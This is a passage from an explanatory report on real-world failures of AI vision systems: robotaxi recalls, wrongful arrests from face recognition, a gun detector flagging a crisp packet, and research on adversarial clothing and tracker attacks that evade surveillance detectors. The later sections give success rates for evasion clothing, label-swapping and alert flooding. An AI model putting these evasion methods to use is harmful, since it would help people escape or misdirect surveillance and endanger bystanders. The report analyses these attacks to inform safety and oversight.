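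Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district soon complained of 19 violations, five of which occurred after Waymo's 5 November letter about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until the 17th.

Later cases are harder to excuse because they happened after the recall update. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It noted that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates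 if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

Waymo may still have fixed the right bug, because cars can pass a bus for several reasons and the filing describes only one. In the incident that prompted the original investigation, the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and drove across in front of it, according to NHTSA. A car in that position has a different view of the lights and the stop arm from one that approaches from behind. NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later incidents, which could be failures to see the signals, failures to act on them, or a mixture.

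### Freeways: the same mistake, many times in a day

Waymo's cars have failed in more than one way at freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 entries into these zones. In six, in Phoenix in April 2026, the cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes these seven to giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, not recognizing the construction zone, or both.

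A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS San Francisco that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up", according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car may have missed the closure, or it may have been avoiding something its planner rated as worse. Neither the passenger's account nor the filing is enough to tell which.

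Five of the six Phoenix entries took place on 19 April, and all seven Bay Area entries took place on 18 May. Errors repeated, as they did in the earlier calculations on altered road signs, but these happened on real roads and without an attacker. A closure that causes an error in one car is likely to cause errors in others running the same software.

The Phoenix closures were also planned, so map data could have flagged them even if the cars' cameras missed them. Waymo's remedy included better handling of planned closures, better recognition, lower speeds in possible construction zones and more help from remote staff. It had updated every driverless car by 29 June and resumed freeway trips.

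The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies, citing Waymo's new filing, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the department cited three cars that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame and one that had tried to get around a Highway Patrol car during a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back.

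Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the United States, and on 19 November it filed the recalls for closed lanes and manual traffic control. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. The circumstances, which the company describes as unusual, had much in common with those it had tried to address in June. Public accounts don't show whether the cars failed to recognize these closures or recognized them and drove in anyway.

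### Smoke, glare and fog

Bad visibility tests perception more directly because it can leave the later stages without usable data. Smoke is a particular problem for a car with several sensors because it can obscure the cameras and the lidar at once. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has recalled its software over heavy smoke.

Tesla's cars have no lidar to fall back on when glare impairs their cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA found a defect. A human driver was supposed to be watching the road, so a crash of this type, like the one in Tempe, requires both the software and the person supervising it to fail.

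People don't reliably catch a self-driving system's errors, even when their job is to monitor a test. NHTSA is investigating Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas. Avride's cars had 16 crashes between December 2025 and May 2026, some with stationary objects, and the Dallas Observer reports that a person was monitoring the system during each crash.

### Are these cars still safer than human drivers?

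Waymo says its cars are much safer than human drivers. According to company figures that Engadget reported in mid-2026, they had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over a comparable distance, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, which covers the school-bus recall, gives earlier Waymo figures: 80% fewer crashes with any injury, 91% fewer with serious injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

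All of these numbers come from Waymo, though a gap this large would be hard to produce through small choices of method alone. The result also depends on which human drivers and roads are used for comparison. Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate, and it withdraws them from flooded areas and freeways when things go wrong, which human drivers as a group cannot do. The figures don't apply to other companies' cars.

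Crash counts are even harder to interpret. The Dallas Observer cites NHTSA figures of 118 crashes nationwide involving automated driving systems in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March. Without the number of miles driven, the drop could reflect safer cars, less driving or late reports. The counts also don't show who caused each crash. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car.

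A single crash can be evidence both for and against the safety of self-driving cars. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, records one injury. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If those speeds are right, the impact had about an eighth of the energy it would have had without braking. Waymo argues that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may be right, but the car was near a school with its view blocked, and investigators will presumably ask whether 17 mph was too fast.

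Self-driving cars can have both a low crash rate and a long list of recalls. None of the closed-lane incidents, the construction-zone entries in the June recall or the cited school-bus violations led to a reported collision, so they don't count toward the crash rate. In some of these cases, the cars hit no one only because no worker or child was in the way. The crash rate measures how much harm the cars have done in the conditions they have met so far. Recalls are better evidence of what could go wrong when those conditions change, for example through deliberate attacks.

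### What accidents can tell us about attacks

An accident can show that a perception error can lead to a collision in a real car, which most attack studies don't test. In Tempe, unstable labels made a complete driving system lose track of a person's movement. In the San Francisco crash, a position error lasting a fraction of a second led the car to choose the wrong maneuver for the next several seconds. In the officer case, a brief obstruction canceled an instruction.

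Accidents don't show how easily an attacker could cause the same errors. The woman in San Francisco was in a position the designers apparently hadn't planned for, and an attacker might be unable to reproduce that with a printed pattern. Manufacturers also fix the flaws that accidents reveal, so an old crash is a poor guide to how current software behaves.

A good crash record is also not evidence that a car can resist attacks. Even if Waymo's 92% figure is accurate, it does not show what would happen at a junction where someone had altered a sign.

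People have interfered with robotaxis in public by much simpler means than making a model misread something. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless Cruise and Waymo cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. The protesters needed no knowledge of the software because they relied on the cars' cautious response. The NTSB's list of incidents with Uber's test cars includes two in which a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped car.

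By contrast, outside research, there appears to be no confirmed case of someone using an adversarial example against a self-driving car in public traffic. The simplest explanation is that few people have a motive and that stopping a car with a traffic cone is easier. But the record would probably miss some cases. A car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may not cause a crash, and nobody may report it. If it does crash, a misreading caused by a printed pattern could look much like an ordinary error in the vehicle's data, unless investigators examined the camera images and found the altered object before anyone removed it. With the dimmed traffic light in Dallas, for example, the car's log alone might not show whether the lamp was worn out or somebody had covered it.

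## How does a surveillance error reach a person?

A false match causes harm only when someone acts on it, and in the worst known cases several people had a chance to prevent that. Some of them compared the same faces as the software and made the same mistake. In one case, reviewers found the error within two minutes, but armed police still came.

### From the camera to the handcuffs

Police photograph suspects from the front in good light, but a bank or shop camera usually films people from above and at a distance. A poor picture contains less information about the person, so strangers become harder to tell apart.

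The similarity threshold then determines whether a resemblance counts as a match. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists a threshold of 0.64 at the port of Holyhead, where a camera scanned 2,038 faces over three days and the system raised no alerts. A score of 0.64 is a point on the software's own scale, not a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more of the people police are looking for.

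A live alert can lead an officer directly to speak to someone on the street. After a search of recorded footage, an investigator may ask a judge for a warrant, and officers who have never seen the original picture may make the arrest.

This affects how easily an innocent person can correct the error. Someone stopped after a live alert can often show identification to prove that she isn't the person on the watch list. Identification doesn't help after a search, because the police already have her correct name and wrongly think she is the person in the footage.

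### Why a search finds a lookalike

Suppose the culprit isn't in the database at all. If m is the chance that pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and the database contains n people, the chance that a search returns at least one innocent person is

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If the false match rate m is one in a million, a search of a 4,000-person watch list has a 0.4% chance of returning at least one innocent candidate. For a database of 10 million people, the chance is more than 99.99%, and the search returns about ten innocent candidates on average.

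A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains better lookalikes. A small town may have nobody who could pass for the culprit, while a database covering much of a country may have several people who could. An investigator therefore can't tell from a strong resemblance whether the search has found the culprit or a lookalike.

Good laboratory results don't show how often this happens. In Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project says the software is nearly perfect in tests with clear photos, but that nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

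### One trial, two error rates

Western Australia's police tested live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, using cameras on or near marked vehicles. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of which were incorrect. The force divides the incorrect alerts by the number of scans to get an error rate of 0.00065%, but 3.1% of the alerts were incorrect.

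The figures had been slightly worse after three months. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports 905,117 scans and 209 alerts at that point, 8 of them incorrect, or 0.0009% of scans and 3.8% of alerts. Chance has a large effect when there are so few errors, and nine false alerts out of 292 are compatible with a long-run rate of about 1.4% to 5.8%.

The rate per scan tells passers-by how likely they are to set off a false alert. The rate per alert matters more to an officer who has just received one. It depends on how many listed people walk past:

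share of alerts that are false = (1 − p)f / [ph + (1 − p)f].

Here p is the share of passers-by who are on the list, h is the chance that the software recognizes one of them, and f is the chance that it raises an alert for anyone else. The formula doesn't include the number of scans. If the police scanned ten times as many people from similar crowds, they could expect about 90 false alerts and 2,830 correct ones. The share of alerts that are false would still be 3.1%, but officers would question ten times as many innocent people.

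If fewer listed people pass by, the share of false alerts rises even though the software works exactly as before:

| Listed people passing by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 283 | 9 | 3.1% |
| A tenth as many | 28 | 9 | 24% |
| A hundredth as many | 3 | 9 | 76% |
| None | 0 | 9 | 100% |

The trial at London railway stations resembled the bottom row. Its 500,000 scans produced one false alert, compared with about three expected at Western Australia's rate, so the software may have been no worse per scan, but the trial produced no correct alerts.

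The number of false alerts also depends on the size of the watch list, because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on it. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks* reports that the list had around 4,000 people early in the trial. A list ten times as long would produce roughly ten times as many false alerts from the same crowd, unless the police raised the threshold. It would produce many more correct alerts only if the added people also walked past.

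Civil liberties groups object to the force dividing errors by all scans. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia would rather judge the system by how many of the arrests end in conviction, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). He is right that dividing by all scans makes errors look negligible. But the conviction rate doesn't measure how accurately the software identifies people, because a court can acquit someone it identified correctly.

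### Angela Lipps: from a candidate to a cell

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Police ran an image of the suspect through face recognition software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. She says she had never been to North Dakota.

Accounts of the search differ. IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* reports that the image came from the fake card, while other outlets mention surveillance footage. The police chief first described the software as an AI function of the state's intelligence center, according to FindLaw. He later learned that the match had come from a nearby department's software, MPR News (2026) reports. The Jerusalem Post identifies the software as Clearview AI's. If the chief's first account was an honest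 mistake, he didn't know which system his department had relied on to identify the suspect.

A detective then compared the match with Lipps's driver's license and social media pictures, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, which cites charging documents. This added very little evidence, because the software had picked Lipps for her resemblance to the suspect, and other pictures of her would probably show the same resemblance whether or not she was guilty. A useful check would have relied on evidence unrelated to her face, such as where she was on the days of the withdrawals.

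Her bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away, but US marshals arrested her on 14 July. Particle.news reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and had no substantive interview until 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) reports that she had no bail in Tennessee and couldn't plead her case until officers took her to North Dakota.

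*The software returns a lookalike → a detective compares more pictures of her face → a judge issues a warrant → marshals arrest the woman it names → nobody checks where she was for five months.*

She left jail on Christmas Eve after prosecutors dismissed the charges without prejudice, which means they could file them again. Police at first said there was more to the arrest than the software, according to MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* (2026), but within a week the chief apologized and admitted mistakes. His interim successor later told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

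The software's error explains why she became a suspect, but not how long she was detained, because one conversation about her bank records could have ended her detention at any time.

### When a witness picks the lookalike

A photo line-up adds the judgment of someone who saw the crime, which a detective's comparison lacks, but police often build the line-up around the software's candidate. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, explains in the Biometric Update article that the software's search is likely to find someone who looks a lot like the culprit, and that a witness is then likely to pick that person even if the match is false.

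If a line-up of six pictures doesn't include the culprit, a witness who picks at random will choose the suspect one time in six, or 17%. But if the suspect closely resembles the culprit and the other five people fit only a general description, such as "white man in his fifties", the witness might be four times as likely to choose the suspect as any one of the others. The suspect's chance would then be 4 in 9, or 44%. A sincere witness with a good memory is even more likely to choose the lookalike.

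ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists Robert Dillon, a Florida man arrested in August 2024 after police in Jacksonville Beach obtained a warrant. A line-up that included Dillon, the software's candidate, had seemed to confirm the match. The list also includes Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in February 2023 after the victim picked an old custody photo of her. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

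A Washington Post investigation, summarized in the Biometric Update article, found shortcuts like these in 15 US police departments. It identified 75 departments that used face recognition, of which 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence, and in 15 of those, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. A department could be counted because of a single case, so these figures don't give the share of arrests that lacked such evidence, and not all of the arrests were mistaken.

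### Kenwood High School: a correction that arrived too late

On 20 October 2025, a camera at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, filmed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, waiting for a ride after football practice. He had a bag of crisps. Omnilert's gun detection software flagged him as possibly armed.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times, to which the students' later lawsuit adds the time of dispatch:

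| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Three officials review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal contacts the school's police officer |
| 7:21 | Police send officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at possible weapons before schools receive an alert, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), but this first human check failed. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that an Omnilert spokesperson said the image closely resembled a gun and that the company "verified and forwarded" it within seconds.

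The second check worked. The school district's head of safety, one of its safety managers and a county police officer responsible for school safety looked at the alert and canceled it within two minutes. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the police search, but the official timeline and the lawsuit both place it before.

The principal was viewing the same alert on her phone. According to the state's inspector general for education, whose findings appear in The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, she opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that zooming in could make someone miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

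Under the district's procedure, its safety office calls the police, and principals receive alerts only for information. But the principal could still call the school's police officer, and did, so canceling the alert did not keep the report from reaching the police. The officer passed the report to the local precinct because it was after school hours.

The report also lost its uncertainty as people passed it on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, the principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

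*Software flags an object → company staff approve the alert → safety officials cancel it → the principal misses the cancellation → she contacts an officer outside the alert system → police respond to an armed suspect.*

Officers pointed guns at four teenagers, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which describes the lawsuit filed in November 2026. According to the lawsuit, the software had given the alert a 90% confidence rating. The students also allege that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims.

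Ten of the fifteen people notified of the cancellation worked for the police department, so police knew about it before they sent anyone. Sending the notification to more people evidently didn't help. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts.

False alerts are routine in a system like this. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A lawyer for the students puts false alerts at 12 a day across the county. If that is right, each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted produces one about every two years. Even at that low rate per camera, the safety office has to dismiss nearly every alert it receives.

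Omnilert says it designed the system this way because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. A stricter threshold would send fewer alerts but miss more guns. Even with the current threshold, the system can't detect a weapon that isn't visible to the camera. An Omnilert system failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, according to an October 2025 CBS News report.

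### Two stops on the street

A false match from live face recognition can be hard for an officer to spot. The Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother. Thompson told the BBC that officers near London Bridge held him for about 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. They let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. Telling brothers apart by face is close to the hardest case for both software and officers. The passport resolved the mistake because it supplied information that wasn't in his face, but Thompson had to prove his own identity.

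An alert from a number-plate reader should be easy to check, because officers only have to compare characters, not judge a resemblance. In San Francisco in 2009, a reader on a patrol car mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's plate. According to the appeals court opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the patrol car's officers couldn't read the plate in the dark, so they radioed in the number from the reader. A dispatcher correctly confirmed that this number belonged to a stolen vehicle, but that check couldn't show whether the reader had read Green's plate correctly. Another officer then saw Green's car and assumed that his colleagues had checked the plate. Police ordered her out at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

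The stolen vehicle was a gray truck, and Green was driving a Lexus. Anyone who compared the two would have found the error.

### The police case

Police argue that the technology finds people they would otherwise miss and that officers catch its mistakes. Western Australia's trial led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. Qazinform describes a woman arrested at a shopping center car park on a warrant outstanding for 426 days, and a 78-year-old man wanted for failing to appear in court over child sex offences.

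British police forces report similarly low error rates. Essex Police scanned 383,356 faces and got 61 alerts, one of them incorrect, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and got about ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, and reported that none led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

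These are good results, and they suggest that live alerts have so far done much less damage than searches. But they come from the forces themselves, and they don't show how many listed people walked past without an alert, which is needed to judge the threshold, or how many of the people arrested would soon have been caught anyway. A report of no arrests also doesn't rule out harm, since Thompson's stop wouldn't count as an arrest.

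Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, compares an alert to a member of the public pointing out a suspect. In both cases an officer has to check whether the identification is correct. The comparison is fair for a single alert, but the system can compare each of 1.4 million faces with 4,000 others, which no member of the public could do.

### Is human review an independent check?

A second check helps if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, 9% of false matches get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, 30% get past, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A car with two identical cameras has the same problem.

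Experiments suggest that people who review a face recognition system's matches often make mistakes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates that a real passport system had selected from a large database, and asked whether each list included the person they were looking for. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adult faces and more than 60% of the time with children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did 20 percentage points better. Practice alone apparently doesn't make people good at this task, but selection and training may.

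Seeing the software's answer can bias a person's own judgment of whether two faces match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, that called the pair the same or different. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as before, but a "same" label made them more willing to accept any pair as a match. The effect was equally strong whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person, so trust in machines alone doesn't explain it.

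Police officers might be more careful than volunteers in an experiment, who don't have to walk up to a stranger afterwards. Western Australia's police force says that its officers check every alert before acting, but Blanch said that each of the nine incorrect alerts led to a conversation with the person concerned. If so, the on-screen check caught none of the errors, and officers discovered them only by talking to people.

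Adding a second reviewer doesn't fully solve this. In a 2024 trial by Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, two trained staff members had to agree on every face match before anyone could act on it. Out of 1,747 alerts across 25 shops, the company reported one misidentification and four other cases in which staff established a customer's identity only after speaking to them. These errors were a small share of the alerts, but two people looking at the same pictures presumably missed each one.

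The Kenwood reviewers did much better, perhaps partly because telling a crisp packet from a gun is easier than telling two similar faces apart, and because they expected most alerts to be false. An officer in a trial where 97% of alerts are correct could be right 97% of the time by approving every alert, and would get little practice at spotting mistakes.

The checks that worked best in these cases used information the vision model didn't have, such as a passport, a bank record or the make of a car. Looking at the face again was least useful when the match was false, because the person matched was a convincing lookalike.

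### Do the errors fall equally on everyone?

Face recognition software can have a low average error rate and still make far more mistakes with some groups than with others. The most detailed public evidence comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), for which NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million images. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. In tests that compared one photo with another, false match rates were generally highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Some of the best algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference between groups.

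Algorithms have improved since 2019, but British tests show that false matches are still more common for some racial groups. The National Physical Laboratory tested the search algorithm used with the UK's Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one match threshold, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false candidate for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. A higher threshold reduces the gap but also produces fewer leads.

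Live systems may do better. According to Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), the force planned to use an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that London's Metropolitan Police also uses. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the London system in 2023, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the threshold the police were using. At lower thresholds it found more false alerts for Black people, so a claim that the algorithm is fair needs to specify the threshold.

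The Metropolitan Police's later figures show how hard it is to check this on the street. Eight of its ten false alerts involved Black people, which the force called statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. Whether the force is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40% and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. If the share was 50%, that would happen about 5% of the time.

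False matches are most common between people of the same sex and ethnic background, so a watch list with a high proportion of Black men will produce more false alerts about Black men, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. Testing the algorithm without the watch list would not reveal this disparity.

At Kenwood, the inspector general found no evidence of bias in the gun detector. The explanation reported in The Baltimore Banner was that the software detects objects and doesn't use race. But a detector that doesn't use race as an input could still misread a dark object more often against dark skin or in poor light. Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part in both the alert and the decision to call the police. Comparing false alert rates between groups of students could test the claim about the alert, but no test of the software could settle the claim about the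 call, because people made that decision.

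## What happens when someone attacks a surveillance system?

Attackers can fool a surveillance system's vision model, for example with patterned clothing, or break into the system's cameras, accounts and data. Fooling the model has often worked in experiments, but there appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal doing it. Break-ins have exposed thousands of cameras to strangers, and one helped a drug cartel identify witnesses, some of whom the cartel killed.

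### Hiding from a person detector

An early attack used a printed square, about 40 cm across, held in front of the body. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed it to stop YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, from detecting people. When they pasted the pattern onto test photos, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found without it. With a square of random noise, it still found 87%, so covering part of the body explains only a little of the drop.

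Those figures come from edited photos. The researchers also filmed people holding the printed square, which often hid them from the detector, but didn't report a success rate. The pattern also worked poorly on detectors with a different design. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on four other detectors, which missed only 25% to 35% of people.

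Newer designs cover whole garments, so the pattern stays in view as the wearer turns. In physical tests, the clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) had a component-level success rate above 90% at most angles around the body. An older garment pattern worked only from some angles, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

### From a missed frame to a missed person

A camera may film someone for many seconds, so missing them in a single frame matters little. The best evidence on evading detection over longer periods comes from Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They printed patterned shirts, trousers and hats and recorded 200 video clips of people wearing them, indoors and outdoors. On average, the detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, and in 39.6% of clips it never detected the wearer.

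This pattern was designed to hide the wearer throughout a walk. A version designed one frame at a time hid the wearer in 71.3% of frames, which is only modestly less often. But it hid the wearer for the whole clip only 4.2% of the time, about one-ninth as often as this pattern did.

The misses also cluster. If each frame were independent, the wearer would go unseen through even a one-second clip of 25 frames only about 2% of the time (0.862²⁵). The actual figure was about 40%, which means the clothing worked almost continuously on some walks and failed repeatedly on others. The same pattern made altered road signs more dangerous in the earlier calculation.

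The per-frame figure may overstate how well the clothing works. The detector probably misses many people seen from steeply above, whatever they wear, and the published comparison doesn't include ordinary clothes. In simulated tests, even the weakest rival pattern's success rate rose from 7% when the camera looked down at 40° to 53% at 70°. This matters less for whole clips. The least effective version of the team's own clothing kept its wearer undetected throughout only 2.1% of clips, so ordinary clothes would presumably do no better.

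A single detection doesn't always lead to an alert, because many trackers wait for several detections before they start following an object. Someone could therefore avoid an alert in more than 39.6% of clips.

As with cars, a tracker can't help with someone who is hidden from the moment he walks into view, because it has no earlier track to continue. Hiding a person the system is already following is harder. The tracker-hijacking paper estimated that this would take a 98% success rate over 60 consecutive frames, and Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) write in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that no attack had yet reached that rate. Zhou and colleagues' clips in which the person stayed fully hidden suggest that clothing can now reach it on some walks, but their tests didn't include a tracker.

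### More cameras, and cameras that record heat

A second camera gives the system another chance to detect the wearer. If each camera never detects him on 39.6% of walks and the cameras fail independently, two cameras both miss him on 16% of walks and three all miss him on 6%. Clothing that works from most angles would evade all the cameras more often than that, because their failures would not be independent.

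There is little direct evidence of what happens when someone attacks a surveillance system. *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021) found that changing the viewing angle significantly altered a patch's success rate. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a patch designed for a single view did poorly against a detector that combined several views. Both results are for flat patches, so they may underestimate how effective a patterned outfit can be.

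Many sites also use thermal cameras at night, and a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may have no effect on them. Long and colleagues made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a pattern that affects both kinds of camera. They report a success rate above 80% in real scenes, including a lift, a shopping mall and a street. The T-shirt worked at viewing angles up to about 35°, but became less effective against visible-light detectors beyond about 30 m.

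The same team's results were less even on standard photo collections, where infrared detectors missed 80% to 89% of people but visible-light detectors missed only 38% to 54%. For the physical tests, the researchers picked the ten patterns that had scored best digitally, which may explain part of the gap between the physical and photo results. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) also reports success, in tests with five volunteers, against several detectors that combine infrared and visible-light images.

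Long's and Zhou's teams ran standard research detectors on video they had recorded themselves, so their results don't show how a commercial surveillance product would respond. Most of the older sign attacks failed on production cars, so these attacks may not carry over to commercial products either. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) reviewed the field in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* and found that most studies stop at digital tests or short-range laboratory trials. Far fewer also vary the distance and camera, follow people over time and combine several types of sensor.

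### When the label moves to someone else

Some attacks target the tracker rather than the detector. These can harm a bystander, whereas hiding attacks mainly benefit the person hidden. Suppose an operator marks a suspect and the software follows him across a square. If an attack makes the tracker move the suspect's label to a passer-by, a guard may stop the wrong person.

Wang, Man and colleagues tested this without a printed pattern. One person moved close to another in a way that the tracker's motion prediction handled badly. The researchers filmed 80 attempts with a rooftop camera and ran the footage through six trackers. The table shows the share of attempts in which the label moved to the other person, with the rate for ordinary crossing paths in brackets.

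| Tracker | Compares appearance | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | No | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | No | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The choice of tracker mattered more than the clothes. Every attempt against StrongSORT on the roof failed, but the attack succeeded 84% of the time in simulation, where a computer planned the attacker's path more precisely than a person can move. DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies mainly on appearance, mixed people up in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary crossings, so an operator using it could easily follow the wrong person without any attack.

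Printed patterns can also disrupt tracking. *PapMOT* (2025) describes patches that make a tracker assign a person a new identity, which breaks the link to that person's earlier movements.

### Failures nobody notices

A guard looking at the right screen can still see someone wearing any of this clothing. But a school district with 9,500 cameras can't have someone watching each one, and an operator who relies on alerts has no reason to check a camera that hasn't produced one. The camera still records the intruder, so investigators can find him later if they learn that something happened and know where to look.

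Face recognition has the same weakness. According to Thys and colleagues, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had earlier fooled face recognition software with printed glasses. If such a disguise worked against a live system, the system would fail to flag a wearer who was on the watch list. British forces delete the biometric data of people who don't match, so no biometric record of the mistake would remain. The published error rates also don't count people the system misses.

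A hood or mask can also hide a face from a camera, which may be one reason criminals have had little need for adversarial patterns.

### Too many alerts

An appearing attack creates false detections, which Dela Cruz and colleagues note can flood a system and distract its operators. The Kenwood reviewers took up to two minutes to cancel one alert. At two minutes each, 30 false alerts an hour would take up all their time and delay their response to a real one.

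A much smaller number of false alerts could still change how officers respond. Western Australia's trial produced 283 correct alerts and 9 incorrect ones in about 19 weeks. An attacker who added two false alerts a day would have made about half of all alerts false. Officers might then take each alert less seriously, or the force might raise the threshold, which would make the system miss more of the people police are looking for.

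This is reasoning from normal operation. The studies of appearing attacks measured what the software reported, not how tired or careless the operators became.

### A correct match to the wrong list

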